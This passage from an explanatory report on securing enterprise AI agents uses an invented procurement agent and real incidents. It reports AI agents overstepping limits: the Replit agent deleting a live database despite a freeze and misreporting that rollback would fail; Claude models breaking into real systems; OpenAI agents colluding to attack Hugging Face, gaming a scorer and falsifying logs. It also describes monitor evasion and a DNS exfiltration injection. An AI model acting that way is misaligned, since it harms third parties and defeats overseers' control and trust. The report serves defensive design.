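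OpenAI's minimum log includes who started the work, the agent and task, the relevant context, the action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. OpenAI advises against keeping all the content, which may be private, so the manufacturer could store a reference to each supplier's email instead of another copy.

The 298 matching changes aren't necessarily legitimate, because a change induced by a false email would also match. To find such changes, someone has to compare each change with the task the agent was doing. For example, a new bank account entered during a task to answer a delivery question warrants a call to the supplier. Even this comparison may show nothing unusual if the agent acted on a false record.

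An intruder on the agent's server can defeat several of these checks at once by using the token from the expected address and altering the harness's log. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to logs. The harness could send each entry straight to a separate system that accepts new entries but no edits.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from the customers of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. OAuth tokens let one application use another on a customer's behalf. Drift, which belonged to the sales software company Salesloft, held them so that it could work with customers' sales records and other systems.

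The main dates come from Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which includes a summary of the investigation by the security company Mandiant, and from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion begins |
| March to June | The attacker downloads code from Salesloft's GitHub account and explores its systems |
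| 8 to 18 August | The attacker uses stolen tokens to export customers' data from Salesforce, which stores sales and support records |
| 9 August | The attacker reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the theft extends beyond Salesforce |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline, and Mandiant's timeline ends |

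The intrusion lasted about five and a half months, but the known exports from Salesforce took place within 11 days. Before that, the attacker had got into Drift's cloud environment and taken the tokens.

The tokens gave access to support cases, customer accounts, user details and sales opportunities. Larsen and colleagues judge that the attacker mainly wanted credentials and searched the exported text for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025), though the attacker may not have taken data from all of them.

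Salesloft announced that it had detected a security issue in Drift but did not say what had alerted it. At least two customers learned of the problem from outside sources rather than their own monitoring. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, on 23 August (Cloudflare, 2025). Elastic, a software company, received no notification but investigated after the public disclosure and found that the theft had exposed one of its email accounts.

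Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from its logs. The attacker first logged in on the evening of 12 August and spent several days studying the records and the system's limits. A broad query on 13 August returned some data. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Cloudflare learned of the theft nearly six days later. It found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, and it saw no suspicious use of them.

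The Drift case shows the danger of stored tokens, but it offers little evidence about prompt injection because nobody had to manipulate Drift's language model. The same theft could have happened through a conventional integration. Drift mattered because it gave hundreds of companies a reason to trust one supplier with access to their records.

The attacker's connections also differed from genuine Drift traffic. Salesloft told its partners that genuine traffic came only from a known list of IP addresses, while the attacker used rented cloud servers and the anonymity network Tor. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from the listed addresses would have blocked those connections. It might not have stopped the attacker for long, because the attacker had access to Drift's cloud environment and could perhaps have sent the requests from there.

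### Scoring each credential

The manufacturer can score the monitoring of each credential on four questions, from 0 to 2:

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a log record its use? | No, or nobody knows | Some actions | Every action, in a log the agent can't alter |
| Does the log identify the task and person? | Only a shared account | The agent | The agent, the task and whoever started it |
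| Does anyone review the log? | No | At fixed times | Alerts go to someone on duty |
| How fast can the company revoke the credential everywhere? | Nobody knows | Within a day, or untested | Within an hour, confirmed by a test |

For work that a timer starts, the "person" is the employee responsible for the timer, and the log should also identify the email that set it off. The invented company's scores might be:

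| Credential | Log | Task and person | Review | Revocation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox token | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Vendor-record access | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payment token | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Old service account | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each credential's lowest score is more useful than its total. The mailbox token and vendor-record access both total 5, but nobody looks at the mailbox log, so its completeness will help only after someone has noticed a problem another way. The company should also consider what each credential can reach. The service account comes first on both lowest score and reach, but the vendor records probably deserve attention before the mailbox, even though their lowest score is higher.

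Staff tend to score their own systems generously, so a score of 2 should require a test. For the second question, the team could pick 20 recent changes at random and try to trace each one to a task and a person. Even if the team traces all 20, the true share of traceable changes could be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. To test revocation, the team can issue a spare credential, revoke it and try it on every system that accepted it.

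### Time to detect and revoke

Exposure is roughly the rate of harmful actions multiplied by the time it takes to detect them and revoke the credential:

exposure ≈ rate × (time to detect + time to revoke)

Suppose an attacker gets the procurement agent to change 40 vendor records an hour. If an alert reaches someone after one hour and revoking the agent's credentials takes another, the attacker changes 40 × 2 = 80 records. Now suppose the company has no alert, but a clerk reviews the changes at 5 p.m. every weekday. An attack that begins just after Friday's review continues for 72 hours until Monday's, plus an hour to revoke the credentials, so the attacker changes 40 × 73 = 2,920 records.

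Revocation takes an hour in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from detection time. Halving the revocation time would save 20 records, while replacing the weekday review with the alert would save 2,840.

The formula needs a few corrections:

- **The number of records.** If the manufacturer has only 1,200 suppliers, the attacker has changed every record after 30 hours, and later detection adds no more false records.
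- **Slow attacks.** An alert at ten changes in an hour would catch this attacker after 15 minutes, for a total of about 50 records with an hour for revocation. An attacker who changed one record each working day would never trigger it and could change about 250 in a year.
- **Recognition.** A review ends the attack only if the reviewer can tell a false bank account from a real one.
- **Lasting effects.** Revocation doesn't correct the false accounts already in the database.

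The formula is least useful when a single action does most of the harm. One deployment job could destroy the backups, and Cloudflare's attacker completed the main export in just over three minutes. Detecting such an action two hours after it begins, instead of a week, may not prevent any of the harm. Early detection could still have helped Cloudflare, because the attacker had been inside its Salesforce system for four and a half days before that export.

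Companies' actual detection times are uncertain. Pogorelec's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports an average of 15 hours for detection and response in a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, a security vendor. At 40 records an hour, that would mean 600 changed records. Some incidents could last much longer than the average. If about 82% of incidents lasted two hours and 18% lasted 73, the average would still be about 15 hours, but nearly one incident in five would reach 2,920 records.

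#### Revoking a credential everywhere

Revocation may take longer than the hour allowed. If the vendor database accepts an eight-hour token until it expires, the attacker could change up to 320 more records after an administrator believes the access has ended. OpenAI also notes that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. If the agent has started a deployment job, staff have to cancel the job as well as stop the agent and revoke the service account.

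Whoever discovers a theft of credentials may be unable to revoke all of them. Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens that it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to revoke those themselves in each connected application. The stolen data also contained credentials, which stayed valid until their owners found and replaced them. Cloudflare disconnected every outside integration from Salesforce, issued new secrets and decided to replace them weekly.

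Automated responses can save time, but they can also shut down legitimate work. OpenAI would limit them to well-bounded actions that the company has approved in advance, and leave ambiguous or serious incidents to people. The manufacturer could reasonably automate a freeze on changes to bank details after ten in an hour, because genuine changes could wait until someone had checked them. Disabling the old service account would be unsuitable for automation while the reporting script still depends on it.

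### How common the gaps are

Surveys suggest that many companies would struggle to investigate an agent's actions, but the figures depend heavily on the questions. In October 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70% of organisations let AI act without a sign-off they would previously have required, and that 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) identifies the survey's publisher as Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated segments. Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets.

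The 70% figure is the share of respondents who said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. It could include a company that lets an agent send routine payment reminders but still has a person approve every payment.

Other results fit this narrower reading. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey published in April 2026, only 13% of organisations reported fully autonomous agents, while 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones. Pogorelec's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval.

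The 49% also needs careful interpretation, because a company that can audit nearly every action should still answer no. When Illumio asked a looser question about how AI reaches data and systems, 84% claimed to have visibility. Rubrik, another vendor, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders. Only 23% reported full visibility of the agents in their environments, and Rubrik thought even that was probably too high. Netskope (2026), a cloud-security company, found that 6% claimed to see their organisation's whole AI pipeline.

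Questions about attribution are closer to what an investigator needs. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. According to Pogorelec's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026), which covers a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks, 40% have trouble reconstructing what their agents did.

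Netskope reports that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted. Almost any audit log records actions after they happen, so this figure mainly shows how few companies check actions beforehand. Netskope's figures on access are more useful for judging how unusual the manufacturer is. Agents could write to email at 40% of organisations and to code repositories at 25%.

These surveys can show what security staff believe about their systems, but they are poor evidence of how well the systems work. For example, in Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, 94% of enterprises trusted that their agents didn't have excessive permissions, but only 33% enforced it. Comparisons within one survey are more reliable than those between surveys, because the same people answered both questions. The sponsors also sell remedies for the problems they report, and a larger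 sample wouldn't correct that. With 1,100 randomly chosen respondents, sampling error would be only about three percentage points, far less than the differences that wording produces.

Incident counts are weaker still. In Illumio's survey, 76% of organisations reported at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, but the examples include AI recommendations that would have created a risk if followed. A smaller share, 24%, said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action. That figure could be too low, since about half the respondents couldn't audit everything their agents did and may not know about such actions.

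## Harm without an attacker

Some of the unauthorised actions that companies report probably involved no attacker. An agent with valid credentials can damage a critical system while doing its assigned work.

The procurement agent could cause harm without an attacker in several ways. It may misread a request. If a manager asks it to "close out" a supplier, meaning settle the last invoices, it might deactivate the supplier's record instead. It may take a shortcut, such as meeting a goal of no overdue invoices by changing the payment terms in the vendor records from 30 days to 90. It may act on a false assumption about its environment, for example by mistaking the live vendor database for a test copy and filling it with made-up suppliers. Or it may repeat an action after an error. If the payment system accepts a $48,000 payment but confirms it late, the agent may treat the delay as a failure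 and submit the payment three more times. The company would then have paid $192,000 for one invoice, with every payment below the $50,000 limit.

### Mistakes and misaligned behaviour

An agent makes a mistake when it acts on wrong information but would have acted acceptably on correct information. Its behaviour is misaligned when it has enough information to show that an action is out of bounds but takes it anyway, or interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. A practical test is to correct the information and rerun the agent from the same point. If it now stops, the original action was probably a mistake.

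The four payments look like a mistake, because a timely confirmation would have prevented the last three. The changed payment terms are more worrying if the agent's instructions state that terms come from signed contracts. Better data and clearer error messages fix mistakes, but they do little when the agent already had the facts. In that case, the company needs a better-behaved model or limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement.

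An attacker and an agent acting in error can use the same access path, because the target system checks only the credential. When no attacker is involved, the path to the backups starts at the agent instead of at a supplier's email. Stopping the agent from reading supplier email would shut outsiders out, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from starting a deployment job by mistake. Removing the account's permission to start jobs works in both cases.

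### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without his explicit permission. According to SaaStr, he had warned it eleven times in capital letters.

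SaaStr had not realised that development and production shared a single database. When the agent's queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands that affected live business data.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025), and The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function as covering database changes. A less persistent customer might have believed the agent and given up on the data. The agent is also the source of the published size of the loss, 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, and of the popular explanation that it "panicked", so neither is reliable evidence.

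It's therefore hard to say whether this was a mistake. The empty results may have led the agent to act as if there was no data to lose, but the freeze prohibited changes regardless of what the database contained.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said in a post reproduced by NDTV that the company had begun separating development and production databases automatically. Fortune also lists better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's documentation now describes a separate production database for published applications. Separation protects live data even if an agent ignores another freeze.

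This is the closest of the public cases to ordinary enterprise use, since it involved a paying customer, a normal product and no attacker. It is a single incident with a 2025 product, so it does not show how often such incidents happen. A company that already separates its databases would have avoided this loss, but the manufacturer's pipeline has a similar weakness because it can change both production and the backups.

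### Claude models that entered real systems

Anthropic tested Claude models on capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and no prompt listed which systems were in scope. In four incidents, covering seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, the models entered real organisations' systems.

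The first account of the incidents was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July. Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. In September it revised that explanation and identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when that could do harm.

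| Model | What it did | What its reasoning assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security vendor's database with a leaked credential | The internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | Lost its target after an automatic shutdown, then broke into a neighbouring system | The neighbours were targets for other contestants |
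| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name | The company was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable, failed to abort the task, then entered a third party's system | The system was part of the exercise |

Anthropic applied something like the test for mistakes to the first three incidents. It restarted the transcripts at chosen points, with edited evidence, and watched what the models did next.

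The replays indicated that Opus 4.7 was mistaken about its permission and negligent in not checking it. It engaged with the real company's site in about 69% of unedited replays, and adding proof that the company was genuine barely changed the rate. A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was read-only. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model almost never checked its permission without prompting, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A procurement agent could make the same error with two suppliers that have similar names.

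Mythos 5 did worse. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it carried on stayed at about 45%. The model was able to interpret the evidence. When Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece in isolation, they judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, but during the incident the model made that judgement in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. A blunt statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

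#### Reminders and exits

Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it received before acting, 55% when one turn came in between, and 40% when three did. An agent's standing instructions usually come much earlier than that. These replays began in transcripts already full of forbidden actions, so the drop may be smaller in an ordinary task, but the top of a prompt is still a poor place to keep a payment policy.

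Giving the agent a way to stop worked better. Anthropic offered the internal model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, provided the model gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model used the command within four turns of the target disappearing. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abort eight times, but the command it needed did not work. A procurement agent that can't match an invoice to an order needs a working equivalent, such as a queue that a person checks.

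#### How far the results carry over

Anthropic considers these behaviours unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. The break-ins are weak evidence about how an invoice agent would behave. The tendency to push past a limit when a task is impossible is more relevant, because it also appeared in simulated software, data and operations work. In tasks that Anthropic designed to be impossible without probing or breaking the sandbox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates don't apply to normal work, but they suggest that the newest models are much better at staying within limits. In a training exercise, Mythos 5 also paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it reasoned, correctly in this case, that it was only in a sandbox.

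The assessment shows that an agent's reasoning can either mislead a model that monitors it or help that model catch harm. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. But the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the reasoning mentioned the harm. The manufacturer could use two checks, one that reads the agent's reasoning and one that sees only the invoice and the payment.

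### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

Impossible tasks also led to the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to attack a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked this way.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked with its staff on the investigation. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, left messages in a shared repository for software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

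The agents were mostly looking for a way to fool the benchmark's scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they reasoned that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

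The false assumption explains the search but not the break-in, which many agents acknowledged in their reasoning was out of scope. One agent concluded: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR scanned about 1,300 transcripts and found no agent that tried to alert a human. Between three and six considered it, but some found no obvious way to do so and others reported to the message board.

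The counts are approximate because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was one of the two involved, and it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified in small tests, which is another reason to keep logs where agents can't write to them.

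Few companies will recreate these conditions. The agents were told to hack and had budgets that lasted for days, and about 95% of those involved were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. When Anthropic tested eight of its production models in a simplified version of the scenario, none attacked the simulated Hugging Face, whereas a variant trained to exploit flaws in its grading did so in 38% of runs. The incident is poor evidence that office agents will band together, but it does show that agents can turn an ordinary shared resource into an unplanned communication channel. If the manufacturer adds a second agent that reads the vendor records, the two agents could pass messages through a free-text field in those records, so that field belongs in the attack graph.

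### Why teams of agents check less

Agents can also become less careful simply because they share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. The experiment covered five models, with about 30 single-agent runs and 30 team runs for each.

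In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

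No program could meet both goals, and teams sacrificed more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against gaining page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A company therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

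Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program. They less often ran the finished program on real data, less often noticed that it would miss patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they did notice. A statistical analysis of the sepsis task shows how much these three behaviours account for:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Share that the three behaviours explain |
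|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any file. The project manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work, and it seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them test more. Using both the safety lead and the document worked most reliably. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

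The explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap itself. A language model judged the three behaviours from the transcripts, and it was given each run's result beforehand, which may have biased its judgement. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. However, the ethics lead also helped in a different kind of work. In tests on ten consulting proposals, teams running Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

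If the manufacturer split its agent into one that reads mail, one that edits records and one that pays, the paying agent might leave checking the bank details to another agent. Putting one agent in charge of the whole transaction takes little effort. But that agent would probably run on the same model and read the same records as the others, so it couldn't replace a check by a person or another system.

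### Analysing control with STPA

In most of these cases, each tool did what the agent asked, and the harm came from how people, agents and systems controlled one another. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such failures in safety-critical systems such as aircraft. The six national cyber agencies recommend system-theoretic methods, including STPA and its security version, STPA-Sec. The manufacturer could apply STPA's four steps to the agent's power to submit payments.

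The team first names the losses it wants to prevent. The company might pay money it doesn't owe, have to halt production because a supplier stops delivering, or take on a commitment that nobody approved. For each loss, the team describes the dangerous condition that comes before it, such as a payment in progress for a purchase that nobody authorised.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back.

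```
Head of procurement
    |  sets tasks and rules     ^  weekly summary
    v                           |
Procurement agent
    |  submits payments         ^  confirmation or error
    v                           |
Payment system
    |  orders transfers         ^  bank statement
    v                           |
Bank
```

In the drawing, the head of procurement learns about payments only from a summary the agent writes. A duplicate payment would appear on the bank statement, but the statement stays in the payment system, so the head of procurement could miss it.

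The third step is to list the unsafe control actions. For each command, an analyst using STPA checks whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for the wrong length of time. A single payment has no duration, so the last row uses a series of payments.

| Way it can be unsafe | Unsafe control action | Possible loss |
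|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent doesn't pay a genuine invoice that is due | The supplier stops delivering |
| Wrongly given | The agent pays for a subscription renewal that nobody approved | An unapproved commitment |
| Wrongly given | The agent pays an invoice that the company has already paid | Money the company doesn't owe |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before anyone has confirmed a supplier's new bank account | Money in a stranger's account |
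| Wrong duration | The agent stops a payment run halfway, or continues it after an error | Unpaid suppliers, or a series of wrong payments |

The last step is to find the causes. STPA assumes that every controller acts on a model of the process it controls, and that this model may be wrong. The company might pay an invoice twice because the agent treats a late confirmation as a failure, because the confirmation never reaches the agent, because the payment system queues the first request and later carries out both, or because a clerk, who also controls payments, has already paid the invoice by hand. The payment system can prevent the duplicate in all four cases by refusing a second payment for the same invoice number. The company would need exceptions for invoices it pays in instalments, and someone other than the agent should approve them.

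William Young and Leveson adapted the method for security as STPA-Sec. The steps are largely the same, but in the last one the team also asks how someone could deliberately cause each unsafe action. A dishonest supplier, for instance, could write that a payment never arrived, and the agent might pay again. This fraud needs no stolen credential, false bank account or hidden instruction, and the rule about invoice numbers stops it too.

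#### Comparison with an attack graph

The two methods find different problems:

| Problem | In the attack graph? | In the STPA of payments? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's email leads to changes in the backups | Yes | No |
| A second route to the backups runs through the reporting script | Yes | No |
| False bank details divert a payment | Yes | Yes |
| The agent renews a subscription without authority | No | Yes |
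| The agent pays the same invoice four times | No | Yes |
| A genuine invoice goes unpaid | No | Yes |

The graph misses the last three because no outsider gains anything that the rules describe. STPA misses the backups because the team analysed only payments. A wider analysis would cover deployment jobs, but only if somebody already knew that the agent could start them. The inventory and the graph are much better for finding that kind of access.

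Most of the work in building an attack graph is collecting the permissions. Software can then rebuild the graph whenever something changes. STPA takes more of people's time. Suppose a control structure has ten kinds of order, and the team asks four questions about each. If each question leads to one unsafe action with three possible causes, the team has 120 causes to discuss. At ten minutes each, that is 20 hours of meetings, or 80 working hours for a group of four from procurement, finance, engineering and security. The result also depends on who attends, since a group without anyone from finance may not know that clerks sometimes pay invoices by hand.

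With only one agent, the manufacturer can use both methods. If it had 200, it could rebuild the graph every night for all of them and reserve STPA for orders that can move money, change vendor records or affect the backups.

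## Limiting what one agent can complete

The manufacturer now has a list of ways its procurement agent could cause harm, with or without an attacker. Each one needs an independent boundary, which is a control outside the agent that still holds when the agent is mistaken or manipulated. An instruction in the agent's prompt isn't independent, because whatever misleads the agent can also lead it to ignore the instruction. The manufacturer could use a limit in the payment system instead, although this may restrict much less than it seems to.

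### Three measures of an agent's power

The manufacturer can use OpenAI's three measures to compare the agent before and after any changes. The reachable surface is the data, systems, actions and destinations an agent can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible despite the enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

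The payment token shows how easily a company can misjudge the last two. The token's $50,000 limit applies to each payment, but nothing limits the number of payments:

greatest loss = limit per payment × number of payments before something stops them

Suppose the company's payment account holds $2.4 million and the agent can submit a payment every three minutes. It could empty the account in less than two and a half hours with 48 payments of $50,000, and every payment would pass the check. If staff noticed after an hour and took another hour to revoke the token, the company would lose $2 million. The limit is also a weak trigger for approval, since the agent could split a $90,000 invoice into two $45,000 payments.

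A daily limit helps, but it resets without anyone checking the payments. Suppose a company's routine invoices come to about $90,000 per working day and it caps each day's total at $150,000. An attack that began just after Friday's 5 p.m. review could take $510,000 before the next review, using the $60,000 left for Friday and the full $150,000 for each of Saturday, Sunday and Monday. If the limit instead renews only after a clerk has compared the payments with the bank statement, the agent can't pay out more than $150,000 between checks.

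*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint in the harness that enforces several limits together through grants of permission. A grant can limit the amount per call, the cumulative amount and the number of uses, and it can set an expiry time. If a grant has an amount limit and the checkpoint can't read the amount in a request, the grant doesn't cover that request.

The manufacturer decides on five changes:

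- The agent gets its own account, which can only read purchase orders, in place of the old service account.
- A gateway outside the agent holds the payment token. It pays only into bank accounts that finance staff have confirmed, and stops at $150,000 until a clerk renews the allowance.
- The agent can propose new bank details, but they take effect only after someone calls the supplier.
- During a task, the agent can read only the relevant supplier's correspondence and reply only to that supplier's recorded address.
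- The company keeps one copy of the backups under an account that no pipeline credential can use.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Mailbox, vendor records, purchase orders, payments, pipeline, production and backups; any email address or bank account | Mailbox, vendor records, purchase orders and payments; recorded addresses and confirmed accounts |
| Effective blast radius | Loss of production and every backup; the whole $2.4 million; every supplier's prices and bank details | Wrong payments to genuine suppliers, up to $150,000 per renewal; errors in the vendor records |
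| Maximum completed effect | One deployment job that destroys production and the backups | $150,000 in wrong payments to genuine suppliers |

The effective blast radius is still larger than the maximum completed effect, because the person making the next decision can make a mistake. A clerk who renewed the allowance on five days without noticing a problem would let through up to $750,000. Both measures also count only the connections the company knows about.

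### Where each boundary fails

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do. In the scheme OpenAI describes, each task gets a token tied to whoever or whatever started it, and the agent's software exchanges that token for a credential that works for one resource and one action. Someone who copied the credential for one invoice couldn't use it on another, or after it expired. A short lifetime offers little protection if an attacker manipulates the agent during the task, since a payment takes only seconds. The credential's scope must also come from a trustworthy source. The purchase order is safer than the supplier email that starts the procurement agent's runs, because a service that worked out the scope from the email would let the supplier choose it.

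A credential broker keeps credentials outside the agent and either makes the call itself or issues temporary access, so the agent never holds a password it could leak. But if the broker checks only the agent's identity, it will carry out a manipulated agent's request. The broker also collects many credentials in one place, as Drift did with its customers' tokens.

OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so the payment system should enforce the payment threshold. A check there applies whichever route a request takes, but it can't catch a valid request with the wrong target. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) ran 25 scenarios in a business application with the AI system's own safety layers switched off. The application's checks caught most of the violations, but two changes to the wrong record got through because the user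 had permission to make such changes and the requests were well formed. With its safety layers on, the AI system can ask the user which of several similar records they mean.

Limits on outbound traffic stop the agent from contacting unknown servers, but data can still leave through permitted destinations. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, maintenance instructions tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, part of the internet's public address book. The value is the server's access key, and whoever controls the domain can read it. AGATE tries to catch this by matching outgoing text against text the agent has read, but in one test, rewritten text got past the check.

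Keeping backups in a separate account protects against the worst outcome on the manufacturer's list, unless the same administrator's login controls both accounts. Backups also fail if damage goes unnoticed for longer than the company keeps copies. If it keeps them for 30 days and nobody notices for 45 days that a deployment job is corrupting the data, every remaining copy contains the damage. The company should test a full restoration, including the accounts and keys that staff would need if production were down.

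### Approving a message after the agent has read the data

Human approval is the most flexible boundary because a person can judge a case that no rule anticipated, but it applies only to the step the person sees. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and drafts a reply. A person who must approve the reply can block it, but the agent has already read the records, and their contents may leave by another permitted path.

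Suppose a false email gets the procurement agent to draft a reply containing every supplier's prices, and an employee rejects the draft. The prices are still in the text the harness sends to the model, and perhaps in the logs and the agent's memory. The agent could put them in a payment reference or in a query to the commercial register it uses to check new suppliers, and an approval rule for email covers neither. Restricting the agent to one supplier's correspondence per task protects the other suppliers' prices on every route, because the agent never has them.

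The approver may also lack the information needed to judge the step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a difficulty that agents add to older problems with consent screens. A request to pay a known supplier $48,000 looks routine unless the screen shows that the agent changed the supplier's bank account yesterday. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, but in this case they also need to see the agent's earlier actions.

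### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two design rules from 2025 aim to break up dangerous combinations of capabilities before anyone has to approve an action. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term prompt injection, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make such an agent send out the private data. Willison doubts that filters can solve this, because a product that stops 95% of attacks still fails by the standards of web security.

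The procurement agent has all three properties, so the rule correctly identifies the risk to suppliers' prices. But suppose the manufacturer removed the agent's ability to send email, make payments or contact anything outside the company, and left a conventional program to pay invoices from the vendor records. The agent would no longer have the trifecta, yet a false email could still get it to change a supplier's bank details in those records, and the program would then pay the next $48,000 invoice to the attacker. The trifecta doesn't cover this path because the attacker takes money and doesn't need private data.

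Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It allows an agent no more than two of three properties in a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

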